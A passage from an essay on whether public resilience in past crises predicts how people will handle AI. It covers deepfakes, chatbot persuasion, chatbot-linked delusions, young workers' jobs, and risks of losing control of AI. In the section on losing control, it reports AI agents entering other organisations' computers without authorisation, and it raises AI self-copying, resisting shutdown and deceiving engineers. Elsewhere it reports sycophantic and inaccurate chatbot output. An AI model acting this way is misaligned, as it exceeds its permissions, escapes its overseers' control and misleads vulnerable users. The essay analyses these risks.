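The World Health Organization, by contrast, announced in March 2022 that anxiety and depression had risen by 25 percent worldwide in the pandemic's first year. The two results may be compatible. Sun and colleagues measured the change in depression at 0.12 standard deviations. Suppose symptoms follow a bell curve and a doctor would diagnose depression in the worst-off 50 of every 1,000 people. If everybody's symptoms then got worse by 0.12 standard deviations, the typical person would hardly notice, but about 64 people in 1,000 would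 be past the doctor's threshold, an increase of more than a quarter.

Real symptoms don't rise together so neatly, and the WHO's figure depends on a model with many assumptions. But the example shows how most people could have coped while services still needed to prepare for many more patients. The predictions of general breakdown were wrong. In the United States, suicides fell slightly in 2020, while deaths from drug overdoses rose by about 30 percent. Neither change would show up clearly in an average of anxiety scores.

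### Two lessons from the pandemic

People have drawn two opposite lessons from Covid-19. One is that elites trusted the public too little. The psychologists Stephen Reicher and John Drury (2021) noted in the *BMJ* that more than 90 percent of people in British surveys said they were following most of the rules. Far fewer isolated themselves when they had symptoms, which Reicher and Drury blamed on lost wages and a lack of practical support rather than weak motivation. On this view, governments should have warned people in February, told them what to do, and paid them to stay at home when they were ill.

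The other lesson is that elites overreacted and harmed people with needless restrictions. In October 2020 three scientists published the Great Barrington Declaration, which called for protecting the old and the sick while everyone else returned to normal life. The political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee argued in their book *In Covid's Wake* (2025) that officials set aside earlier plans that cast doubt on the value of closures, and treated reasonable critics as enemies. Their best evidence comes from schools. Bastian Betthäuser and colleagues (2023) combined 42 studies from 15 countries and found that pupils had lost about a third of a year's learning, with larger losses among poorer children.

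The UK inquiry mostly supports the first lesson. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, a summary from November 2025, Hallett rejects the criticism that the lockdown of 23 March 2020 was wrong, but says that earlier failures to act had made it necessary. Garden Court North Chambers' *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 2 Report finds “inexcusable” mistakes* (2025) gives the inquiry's best-known figure, about 23,000 avoidable deaths in the first wave.

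That number, which comes from a model of England locking down a week earlier, is open to challenge. Heneghan and Jefferson (2025), in *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published*, complain that the inquiry often takes premises at face value and does not ask why advisers accepted mistaken ideas such as behavioural fatigue. Both are prominent critics of lockdowns, but their complaint is reasonable. The statistician Simon Wood (2021) worked backwards from the dates of deaths and concluded that infections were probably already falling before the lockdown began. If he is right, the legal order achieved less than the model assumes and people's earlier, voluntary caution achieved more. That would weaken the argument for compulsion but strengthen the argument for telling people sooner.

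Sweden's experience partly supports both lessons. It kept most schools for younger children open and relied mainly on advice. In 2020 it had many more deaths per capita than Norway or Finland, but over the first three years its excess mortality was among the lowest in Europe. An official Swedish commission concluded in 2022 that the voluntary approach had been broadly right, but that the government should have acted earlier and more forcefully in the first weeks. Swedes live in small households and trust their government more than most people do, so the same advice may not have worked as well in other countries.

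### Whether governments should manage fear

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made the best case that governments should sometimes protect people from their own alarm. In *Probability Neglect* (2002) he argued that when an outcome is vivid and frightening, people attend to how bad it would be and largely ignore how likely it is. He drew on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people how much they would pay to avoid various risks:

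| Risk | To avoid a 1 percent chance | To avoid a 99 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| A painful but harmless electric shock | $7 | $10 |

People weighed a possible loss of money roughly in proportion to its probability. When they imagined the shock, they would pay almost as much to avoid a remote chance of it as to avoid a near certainty.

Neglecting probability can be deadly. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more people died on the roads in the following year as a result. Sunstein adds that fear is unpleasant in itself, and that frightened voters push governments into expensive measures against small risks. He wants officials to inform people, not lie to them, and wants experts with some protection from public pressure to weigh the likely costs and benefits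 of each policy. If people are still afraid after hearing the facts, he thinks a government may reasonably spend some money to calm them.

The Greek abortions fit this account very well. Sunstein's own use of it in 2020 was less successful. In a Bloomberg column on 28 February about the cognitive bias that was making people panic over the coronavirus, he wrote that many were "more scared than they have any reason to be". He acknowledged that nobody yet knew how bad things would get. A month later he defended very strict precautions on the basis of the numbers, which had changed by then, so he did not contradict himself. But an official who read the February column might well have concluded that fear was the main problem that week.

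In *Fear of Democracy* (2006), the law professor Dan Kahan and the psychologist Paul Slovic, with Donald Braman and John Gastil, replied to Sunstein's broader theory by arguing that many disagreements about risk are really disagreements about how to live. In their survey of 1,800 Americans, people's cultural values predicted their views on nuclear power, guns and other dangers better than factors such as education or income did. People who prized individual freedom and a clear social order worried less about nuclear power than people who prized equality and solidarity. Experts have such values too. Kahan and Slovic argued that officials who dismiss the public's fears as errors may override what citizens care about while believing that they have only corrected factual mistakes.

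Slovic's earlier research had shown that ordinary people judge a hazard by the expected number of deaths and also by whether they chose the risk, whether they can control it, and whether it could kill many people at once. A woman who accepts the risk of driving to work may resent a smaller risk from a nearby power station because nobody asked her about it, rather than because she has miscalculated.

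Sunstein answered that values often shape beliefs about facts, and that a democracy need not act on a belief just because people sincerely hold it. He is right about many of the questions in these cases, such as whether milk near Chernobyl was safe for children in May 1986. The answer did not depend on anybody's view of equality. Kahan and Slovic's argument is stronger for questions such as how much schooling a country should give up to protect older people, which no expert can answer by calculation alone.

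Neither side's theory explains Three Mile Island very well. The woman who left had no reliable estimate of the risk that she could have neglected, because the company had been wrong about the reactor and the regulators were wrong about the hydrogen. Officials can also neglect probability, even with expert advice. At Fukushima, some officials moved dying patients onto buses to protect them from cancers that would have taken years to develop.

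## AI harms that depend on how people respond

Several of the harms people fear from AI depend on how voters, employers or lonely people respond to it, so claims about public resilience are directly relevant to those harms.

Many experts doubt that people will cope with AI. *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure and radical change* reports the views of 386 technology experts, canvassed between December 2025 and February 2026 by the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in North Carolina. In that canvass, 82 percent expected AI to play a significantly larger role in daily life within ten years. Forty-five percent said people would be "a little" or "not at all" resilient in the face of that change, while about half expected people to be somewhat to very resilient.

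The centre did not choose its experts at random, so the 45 percent describes only those who replied, not experts in general. Each expert had to guess both how powerful AI would become and how people would react to it, so two who gave the same answer may have imagined very different futures. They also meant different things by resilience. Many wrote that most people would passively accept the influence of AI and feel no need to be resilient. Someone who calmly lets a chatbot choose her mortgage may be making a mistake, but she isn't failing to cope in the sense disaster researchers mean.

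The experts based their answers on their knowledge of technology and their general view of human nature, not on measurements of public behavior. The third-person effect would lead most of them to expect other people to be less resilient than themselves. The optimists had no better evidence. One of them, Adam Thierer, predicted that the arrival of AI "will be our finest moment". Many of the worried experts asked for independent audits and ways to contest automated decisions, which suggests that they doubted whether individuals could cope alone, not whether a well-governed society could.

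Four narrower alarms are easier to test, because each has had a few years to come true.

### Forged content in elections

In January 2024, with elections due in dozens of countries, the World Economic Forum published a survey in which experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. Much of the worry was about deepfakes, images, recordings or videos made with AI to imitate a real person.

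Some alarming examples had already appeared. Two days before Slovakia's election in September 2023, a fake recording circulated in which the liberal leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss rigging the vote, and his party later lost. In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which a deepfake of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in the state's primary. The political consultant behind the calls said he had wanted to alert people to the dangers of AI.

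Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier (2023) had argued in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* that such fears were overblown. They accepted that AI makes falsehoods easier to produce, but said that the internet already held far more of them than anyone could read, and that a small minority who went looking for them did most of the reading. Forgers also didn't need better tools, since putting a false caption on a real photograph is easy and often works. They doubted that AI would let campaigns tailor lies to each voter with much success, because a campaign would still need to know the voter and get her attention, and tailored messages had not proved much more persuasive than ordinary ones.

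Later counts mostly support them. The Alan Turing Institute in London found only 27 pieces of AI-made content that went viral during the British, French and European Parliament elections of 2024. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined all 78 election deepfakes in *WIRED* magazine's worldwide collection and found no intent to deceive in half of them. In Venezuela, for example, journalists used AI newsreaders to avoid arrest. Kapoor and Narayanan judged that people could have made most of the deceptive deepfakes cheaply without AI. Meta, which owns Facebook, said that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation its fact-checkers identified around major elections in 2024.

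Meta had an interest in reporting a low figure, and all such counts miss fakes that spread in private. Researchers will probably never see a false voice message sent round a family's WhatsApp group. The prevention paradox may also apply, with precautions averting some of the harm that people feared. Within weeks of the New Hampshire hoax, American regulators ruled that AI voices in unsolicited automated calls were illegal, and OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of candidates in the month before the presidential election. But a determined forger could have used an image generator with fewer restrictions, so these precautions probably explain only part of the calm.

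Days before Ireland's presidential election in October 2025, a deepfake news bulletin appeared online showing the leading candidate, Catherine Connolly, withdrawing from the race. She denounced it at once and won with 63 percent of the vote. Because she was far ahead in the polls, her victory is weak evidence of what a good forgery could do on the morning of a close election.

Alarm about manipulation had a much larger effect in Romania. In December 2024 the constitutional court annulled the first round of the presidential election after the intelligence services described a coordinated TikTok campaign for Călin Georgescu, the far-right candidate who had come first. The campaign seems to have depended more on paid influencers and networks of accounts than on deepfakes. The court may have been right to act, but it threw out more than nine million votes, and critics complained that the published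 evidence did not show how many voters the campaign had swayed. Romanians voted again in May 2025 and elected a centrist.

Warnings about deepfakes can also help liars, because a politician caught on camera can claim that the recording is fake. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely said that a photograph of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris was AI-generated. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested this kind of denial in experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who dismissed a real scandal as misinformation won back some support when the evidence was a written report, but not when it was a video. It was reassuring that people still trusted video at the time, but it will be less so if convincing fake videos become common.

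### Machines that argue back

Simon, Altay and Mercier were mostly concerned with content that people read or watch, whereas a chatbot can answer objections. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured what difference this makes. Nearly 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with one of 19 AI models, and then rated the statement again. The researchers instructed the models to argue for a particular side and compared the results with those of people who had no such conversation.

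A typical conversation with an AI model moved people's views by about 9 points. Two of the models were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message. Models were more persuasive when told to focus on facts and evidence than when told to use stories or appeal to moral values. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average, as sceptics had argued in 2023. But the most persuasive methods also tended to make the models less accurate. When one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions.

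*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint released in June and later revised, compared AI with skilled human persuaders, which the experiments above did not do. Participants discussed one of ten British policy questions by text without being told whether their partner was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the questions, received pay for about eight hours of preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

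| Persuader | Average shift, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | 13 to 14 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations, but it narrowed the gap only a little. A debater's typical reply had 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage seems to come from how many claims it can make rather than from rhetorical skill.

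In a further experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to the AI raised it by about 21 pence, compared with a conversation about something else.

The argument that AI persuades no better than people is therefore out of date, at least for text conversations. It was reasonable when researchers made it, because early systems were about as persuasive as ordinary people and less persuasive than professional debaters. But hardly anyone uses those systems now, so the results are no longer reassuring.

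But a 13-point shift in an experiment is very different from a 13-point shift in an election. The participants were paid, and nobody argued the other side. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, longer than most voters would spend discussing housing policy with a stranger. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of the human persuaders was too small to detect.

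Opinions on a policy are also easier to move than votes. A *Nature* study by Hause Lin and colleagues (2025) came closer to a real election by having chatbots argue for presidential candidates before the 2024 American vote. A chatbot that favoured Harris moved Trump's supporters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments before the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, chatbots moved opposition voters by about ten points.

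Suppose a campaign in a district of 100,000 voters persuades 3,000 of them to talk to its chatbot, and 5% of them switch sides. Each of those 150 people takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the gap changes by 300 votes. That could decide a very close race but not an ordinary one, and the other candidate may have a chatbot too. By 2026, according to Hackenburg and colleagues, political campaigns and covert influence operations were reportedly using AI to hold text conversations with voters.

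People can change their minds in response to new information and still be resilient, provided the information is true. Worryingly, participants could hardly tell whether it was. Inaccurate claims persuaded them about as well as accurate ones, and people whose partner had made more false claims were barely more likely to suspect it of making things up. Simon, Altay and Mercier's best argument is that most people never see much misinformation. That argument does not apply to someone already deep in conversation with a machine that is misinforming them, but it does suggest that the number of voters who have such conversations may matter more than how persuasive each one is.

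### Distress and delusion among chatbot users

In 2023 the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to psychosis, a loss of contact with reality. He had no cases to report at the time. Two years later psychiatrists and journalists were describing many cases of what they called "AI psychosis", which is not a medical diagnosis. Keith Sakata, a psychiatrist in San Francisco, said in August 2025 that he had seen 12 patients that year who had been hospitalized after losing touch with reality in connection with AI.

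One case report shows how hard it is to tell whether a chatbot caused a delusion. A 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot, which told her "You're not crazy". But she was also grieving, taking a prescribed stimulant and very short of sleep, any of which might have contributed. The chatbot may have caused the delusion, deepened one that was already forming, or merely supplied its subject, as radio and television have for other people's delusions.

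In October 2025 OpenAI published its first estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of mental health crises. In a given week, about 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The company cautioned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so the estimates might change.

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07 percent is 560,000 people. Someone raising the alarm can fairly say that more than half a million people who may be losing touch with reality use a company's product every week. Bad advice to even a small share of them could do a great deal of harm.

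Someone who wants to reassure people can cite the same figure. About 4 adults in every 1,000 have a psychotic disorder in a given year. At that rate, 800 million adults would include about 3.2 million people with one, far more than 560,000. The comparison is rough, because it compares signs in one week's messages with diagnoses over a year, and because many people who are ill don't mention it to a chatbot. But it shows that the 560,000 need not include anyone whom ChatGPT made ill.

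New cases pose the same problem. Psychotic disorders begin in roughly 27 people per 100,000 each year. Among 800 million people, that would be about 216,000 a year, or more than 4,000 a week, even if chatbots had no effect. Many of these people would have been using ChatGPT as they became unwell, and their families would find the conversations afterwards. One would therefore expect a few hundred distressing newspaper stories whether chatbots were harmless or raised the risk by a tenth, which would cause more than 20,000 extra cases a year.

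Better evidence has begun to appear. Østergaard and his colleagues searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark and found 38 whose use of chatbots seemed to have harmed their mental health, in some cases by reinforcing delusions. The records may miss some cases, because doctors do not routinely ask about chatbots or write down the answer. In 2025 researchers at OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed about 1,000 people for four weeks and found that the heaviest users were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. But the participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use. The same problem complicated the dispute over social media and adolescents.

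Courts have to decide individual cases. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility and said the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more lawsuits followed in November. Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, agreed in January 2026 to settle with families who had brought similar claims. A settlement does not establish what caused a death, but the transcripts can show whether a chatbot responded badly in a particular case, which overall rates cannot show.

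Disaster research is less reassuring about these harms than about earthquakes. People in a burning building look to one another, and frightened people usually check a warning with someone they trust. A person alone with a strange idea may check it with a chatbot instead, and chatbots tend to agree. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

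OpenAI could correct that fault quickly because it controls the product, which gives some support to the adaptation claim. It later added parental controls and reported that a newer model gave far fewer unsafe answers in conversations about mental health. But OpenAI designed the tests behind that result and holds most of the data, so outsiders can't yet say how much safer its users are.

### Jobs for young workers

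In 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. His deadline is still some way off, but economists have been looking for early signs of job losses among young workers, who tend to do simpler, more standardised tasks. Two American papers from late summer 2026 seem to contradict each other.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They found no widespread job loss. But in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, employment of people aged 22 to 25 was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that age group's employment in less exposed work. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

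The 19 percent is how far young people's employment in the more exposed occupations fell behind their employment in the others, not the share of young people who lost their jobs. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, young people's employment fell by about 11 percent in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the others. For every 100 jobs at the start, there were 89 in the first group and 110 in the second at the end, and 89 is 19 percent less than 110. Firms hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of those they already employed.

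Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey instead. They studied people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education, focusing on June, July and August, when new graduates are looking for work. Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026) reports the results. Unemployment in this group was 7.3 percent in the summer of 2026, within the range of the previous four summers, from a low of 6.3 percent in 2022 to a high of 7.8 percent in 2024. It had not risen significantly relative to unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Fairlie and Wu still found no significant increase when they included graduates who wanted a job but were not actively looking for one.

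Both papers can be right, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer and becomes a sales assistant isn't counted as a programmer but isn't unemployed either. By a rough calculation from the payroll figures, about 57 of every 100 jobs that people aged 22 to 25 held in November 2022 were in the more exposed occupations and 43 were in the others. An 11 percent fall reduces the 57 to about 51, and 10 percent growth raises the 43 to about 47. The total is about 98, so young people's employment hardly changed, although the kind of work they did changed a good deal.

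Growth elsewhere made up for about two-thirds of the lost jobs, which gives the adaptation claim some support. But employment of people aged 35 to 40 at the same firms grew by 11 percent over the period, so young workers were falling behind. The calculation also can't show whether graduates who changed direction found work that used their degrees.

AI may not have caused the shift. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not as an estimate of AI's effect. They found a gap of 18 percentage points among young workers between the most exposed fifth of occupations and the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cut the gap to 9 points, and also adjusting for interest rates and remote work cut it to 8, which could be due to chance. They reply that AI may do harm by replacing the kind of knowledge that people learn at university, in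 which case adjusting for education would hide part of the effect. This is plausible, but it makes their claim harder to test.

Remote work is the main rival explanation. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) quotes Harvard economist David Deming, who says hiring of junior staff began to fall about six months before ChatGPT's release. He thinks employers are less keen to train a beginner who works from home. Fairlie and Wu also found some sign that unemployment in 2026 was higher where remote work was more common. The payroll data fit this explanation less well, because adjusting for remote work alone still left a gap of 15 points. Many jobs that people can do from home are also exposed to AI, so the two causes are hard to separate.

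Employers' expectations of AI may affect hiring as much as what the technology can do. For *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) surveyed managers at 1,435 German firms, most of whom used AI at least several times a week. On average, they expected AI to reduce their hiring over the next two years, more for beginners than for experienced staff. The researchers also randomly assigned managers to imagine needing extra capacity for either standardised tasks or tasks that required judgement. Managers assigned the judgement tasks were about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a beginner.

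The expectation that AI will soon do junior workers' jobs can partly fulfil itself. If managers stop recruiting because they believe it, young people lose those jobs whether or not the belief is correct. Some firms may also use AI as an excuse for cuts they already wanted to make, as the investor Marc Andreessen has argued. The public's resilience has little to do with the cause in either case, though it will affect how well young people recover.

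The household survey will show fairly soon whether unemployment among graduates is rising. According to Infobae, Fairlie and Wu think the class of 2027 and later classes could be hit harder if firms use AI more intensively. It will take much longer to find out whether firms can do without beginners. Rost and Stephany ask how companies will develop the experienced staff they still want if AI does the work people used to learn from. A firm that stopped training juniors in 2026 might not notice a shortage of experienced staff until the 2030s, and correcting the mistake would then take years.

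## Whether the record says anything about losing control of AI

Loss of control over AI, unlike a forged video or a hiring freeze, would do harm however people responded. If an AI system had copied itself onto computers its makers could not reach and was resisting their attempts to shut it down, people staying calm and helping their neighbours would do little to stop it.

The behaviour claim, that people under threat mostly stay orderly and cooperative, has little bearing on the danger of losing control of AI, because orderly behaviour has no effect on whether we lose control. It would matter afterwards, if there were survivors to look after one another, and to some extent beforehand, because officials who trust the public have less reason to hide a warning.

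The interest claim concerns the people who describe the danger, not the danger itself. In the autumn of 2026 Anthropic was preparing to go public, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A company in that position might exaggerate how fast its models are improving to impress investors, or play down the danger to keep regulators away. Because it has an incentive to do either, its incentives can't show which it is doing.

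Anyone who finds history reassuring about losing control of AI must therefore rely on the other two claims, that societies adapt and that past alarms mostly proved exaggerated.

### The case that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who examined the election deepfakes of 2024, make the best case that societies can adapt to advanced AI. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, 2025), they use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep under control, and that doing so requires neither drastic laws nor a technical breakthrough. The term allows for large effects, since they also apply it to electricity and the internet.

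Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion, which people often confuse. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the spread of its use through society. Methods can improve suddenly, but products, habits and institutions change slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor think that most of the benefits and risks come from the use of AI.

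Failures of AI tools are one reason for the delay. In medicine, they make hospitals and regulators cautious. Epic, a maker of hospital software, offered a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed that the patient is ill.

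People also change slowly where safety is not at stake. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity made little difference to productivity statistics, because factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their factories around production lines. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

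Practice in the real world is also slow. The program AlphaZero became better at chess than any human after only a few hours of playing itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice, but it took more than two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to control AI by ordinary means, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do. They reason that a company would not give a system important decisions until it had proved reliable in smaller ones, so people would probably discover that it misinterpreted instructions while the damage was still small. To defend against catastrophe, they recommend resilience, mainly of institutions and infrastructure. They oppose drastic restrictions, such as confining powerful models to a few companies. If AI turns out to be a normal technology, they argue, such restrictions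 would worsen its most likely harms, including inequality.

This argument is much better than a list of past alarms about bicycles, because it explains why the future should resemble the past. But Narayanan and Kapoor say they are describing the median outcome, and they don't assign probabilities to the others. Their forecast could be right and it could still make sense to prepare for losing control of AI, just as homeowners who don't expect a fire this year still buy insurance.

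Their reliance on slow diffusion is a bigger problem. They say their argument holds however fast methods improve, because the risks come mainly from deployment and not from development. But while a hospital may take ten years to adopt a new model, the engineers who built it can use it the same week to help build the next one. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's recent gains came from models it had not released.

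In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote an article for the magazine *Asterisk* with some of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario from earlier that year in which AI kills most of humanity in 2030. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people can, and that such a system would not be normal if it arrived soon. Narayanan and Kapoor did not expect one soon, so much of their disagreement with the forecasters is about when it will arrive, which we can't learn from the history of electricity.

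### Adapting by trial and error

Societies usually adapt by making a mistake, noticing it and changing the rules. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes, and automated trading seems to have played a part. Prices mostly recovered that afternoon, and regulators then introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast. Leaded petrol was a slower and far worse mistake, but people were still able to ban it.

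This method works only if someone can still correct the mistake afterwards, which loss of control rules out. A long record of successful corrections is therefore weak evidence about loss of control, unless smaller failures come first and teach people what they need to know.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave this worry a general form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom hypothesises that if invention continues, people will eventually draw a black ball, and that it will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless governments have become much better at preventing crime and cooperating with one another.

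Bostrom's main example is the nuclear bomb. Making one requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce because of the laws of physics, not because anybody was careful. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists had discovered that anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. Lawmakers could not have learned to control this by trial and error, because some of the first errors would have destroyed cities.

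Experts can also miscalculate. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo, which its designers expected to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in it would add nothing to the explosion. Fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Physicists had also relied on a calculation before the first atomic test in 1945, when they correctly concluded that the bomb would not set fire to the atmosphere.

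Bostrom's urn can't show that a black ball exists, let alone that AI is one, and he doesn't claim that it can. The image is also misleading in one respect, because technologies, unlike balls, seldom arrive complete. Companies have released AI in many versions, and each gave people a chance to find faults. Bostrom's possible remedies are frightening too. One is constant surveillance of everyone, and a government with that power could do lasting damage of its own.

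Both sides can find support in the events of 2026. Several times that year, AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, got into other organisations' computers without authorisation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated one such incident and lists the investigation in its *Featured Research*.

People who fear losing control of AI see systems that did things nobody had asked for while developers were still testing them, and conclude that slow adoption by hospitals and factories protected no one. Those who consider AI a normal technology see a security failure with familiar remedies, such as isolating test systems properly and giving agents fewer permissions. People noticed the intrusions and survived them, as adaptation requires. But the lessons will apply to later systems only if those systems fail in similar ways and people can still see the failures.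 Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception by AI as an engineering problem. They may be right, but engineers learn from failures they know about, and they would notice fewer failures in a system that was good at deceiving them.

### What "people were wrong before" could prove

In *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander asks what stories about past alarms have to do with AI. The title refers to old fears of coffee. Charles II of England ordered the coffeehouses to close in December 1675 because he thought they bred sedition, but he backed down before the order took effect. Coffee did no great harm, and people tell such stories to suggest that AI won't either.

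Alexander asks what the story could prove. It shows that an alarm can be false, which nobody denies, but not that alarms are always false, since the warnings about asbestos were true. It could be one case in a count of how often alarms are false, but someone would have to do the count, and that proved hard even for chemicals and medicines.

If someone fears AI only because clever people do, examples of clever people being wrong should make her less confident. Those examples are much weaker evidence against a warning that comes with reasons, because she can examine the reasons.

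People can sometimes check a warning about the end of the world in advance. In 2008 opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, went to court because they feared that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists replied that cosmic rays had been causing collisions at least as energetic in the atmosphere for billions of years without destroying the Earth. No such evidence exists for machines more capable than people, so nobody can dismiss the fear of them in the same way, though that doesn't make the fear correct.

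### A worked example with fifty warnings

An illustrative calculation shows how much the track-record claim depends on its assumptions. Suppose a historian has found 50 warnings (an invented number) that some new technology would end civilisation, all of them wrong, and wants to know the chance that the next one is right.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had a rule for such cases. It adds one to the number of times something has happened and two to the number of times it could have happened:

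(0 + 1) / (50 + 2) = 1/52, or about 2 percent.

Without the additions, the answer would be zero, which would mean that something that has not happened in 50 cases could never happen. The rule assumes that, before the historian looks at any cases, every rate of true warnings from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely.

A figure of 2 percent favours the sceptics, but a risk that size can still be too high to accept. Few people, for example, would board an aeroplane with a 2 percent chance of crashing.

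The 50 warnings may also amount to far fewer pieces of evidence. If ten writers in the 1950s predicted the same nuclear war and it never came, they were all wrong together and should count roughly once. Mueller's century of failed prophecies has repeats of this kind. If the 50 are really five independent warnings, the calculation becomes:

(0 + 1) / (5 + 2) = 1/7, or about 14 percent.

The historian has learned nothing new about the past, but her estimate is more than seven times as high.

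The 14 percent figure is not a good estimate of the risk from AI, because Laplace's rule makes warnings far too likely to be right. It gives the first warning, with no record behind it, an even chance. Even after 50 failures, it implies about an even chance that at least one of the next 50 warnings will come true. A more sensible historian might start by estimating that one such warning in 100 is right, and hold that estimate as firmly as if she had already seen 100 cases. Her estimate would fall to 1 in 150 after 50 failures, or to 1 in 105 after five. Whichever count she used, the record would barely change her estimate, which would depend almost entirely on why she chose one in 100 and whether the warning about AI resembles the others.

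Survivorship is a harder problem, because nobody would be left to record a warning of human extinction that came true. Imagine 1,000 planets where each warning has a 1 percent chance of coming true, and another 1,000 where each has a 10 percent chance. After 50 warnings, people remain on about 605 of the safer planets and about five of the more dangerous ones. Historians on all of these roughly 610 planets find the same record of 50 warnings, none of which came true.

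Bostrom, Milan Ćirković and Anders Sandberg described this problem in 2010 and called it the "anthropic shadow". They argued that people will underestimate a danger if they judge it by a record that the danger would have erased. In the strongest version of this view, the 50 failures provide no evidence, because no historian could have found anything else.

Critics reply that 605 of the 610 surviving planets are safe, so a historian who finds herself alive is probably on a safe one. A story that the philosopher John Leslie told in a different debate supports the critics. A prisoner faces a firing squad of 50 marksmen, and all of them miss. He should suspect that they meant to miss. It would be foolish to dismiss the question just because he wouldn't be alive to ask it if they had hit him.

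Philosophers still disagree about whether a person may treat her own survival as evidence. If she may, the record supports a low estimate of the risk and the earlier calculations stand. Otherwise, she is left with what she believed before she looked at the record.

The objection, however, fully applies only to records of dangers that would kill everyone. Many of the prophets predicted the ruin of Europe or a nuclear war, and some people would have survived either to record it. A partial loss of control over AI would also leave witnesses. The absence of a catastrophic one is therefore evidence, but only about the systems people have built so far.

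### Bregman's better forecasters

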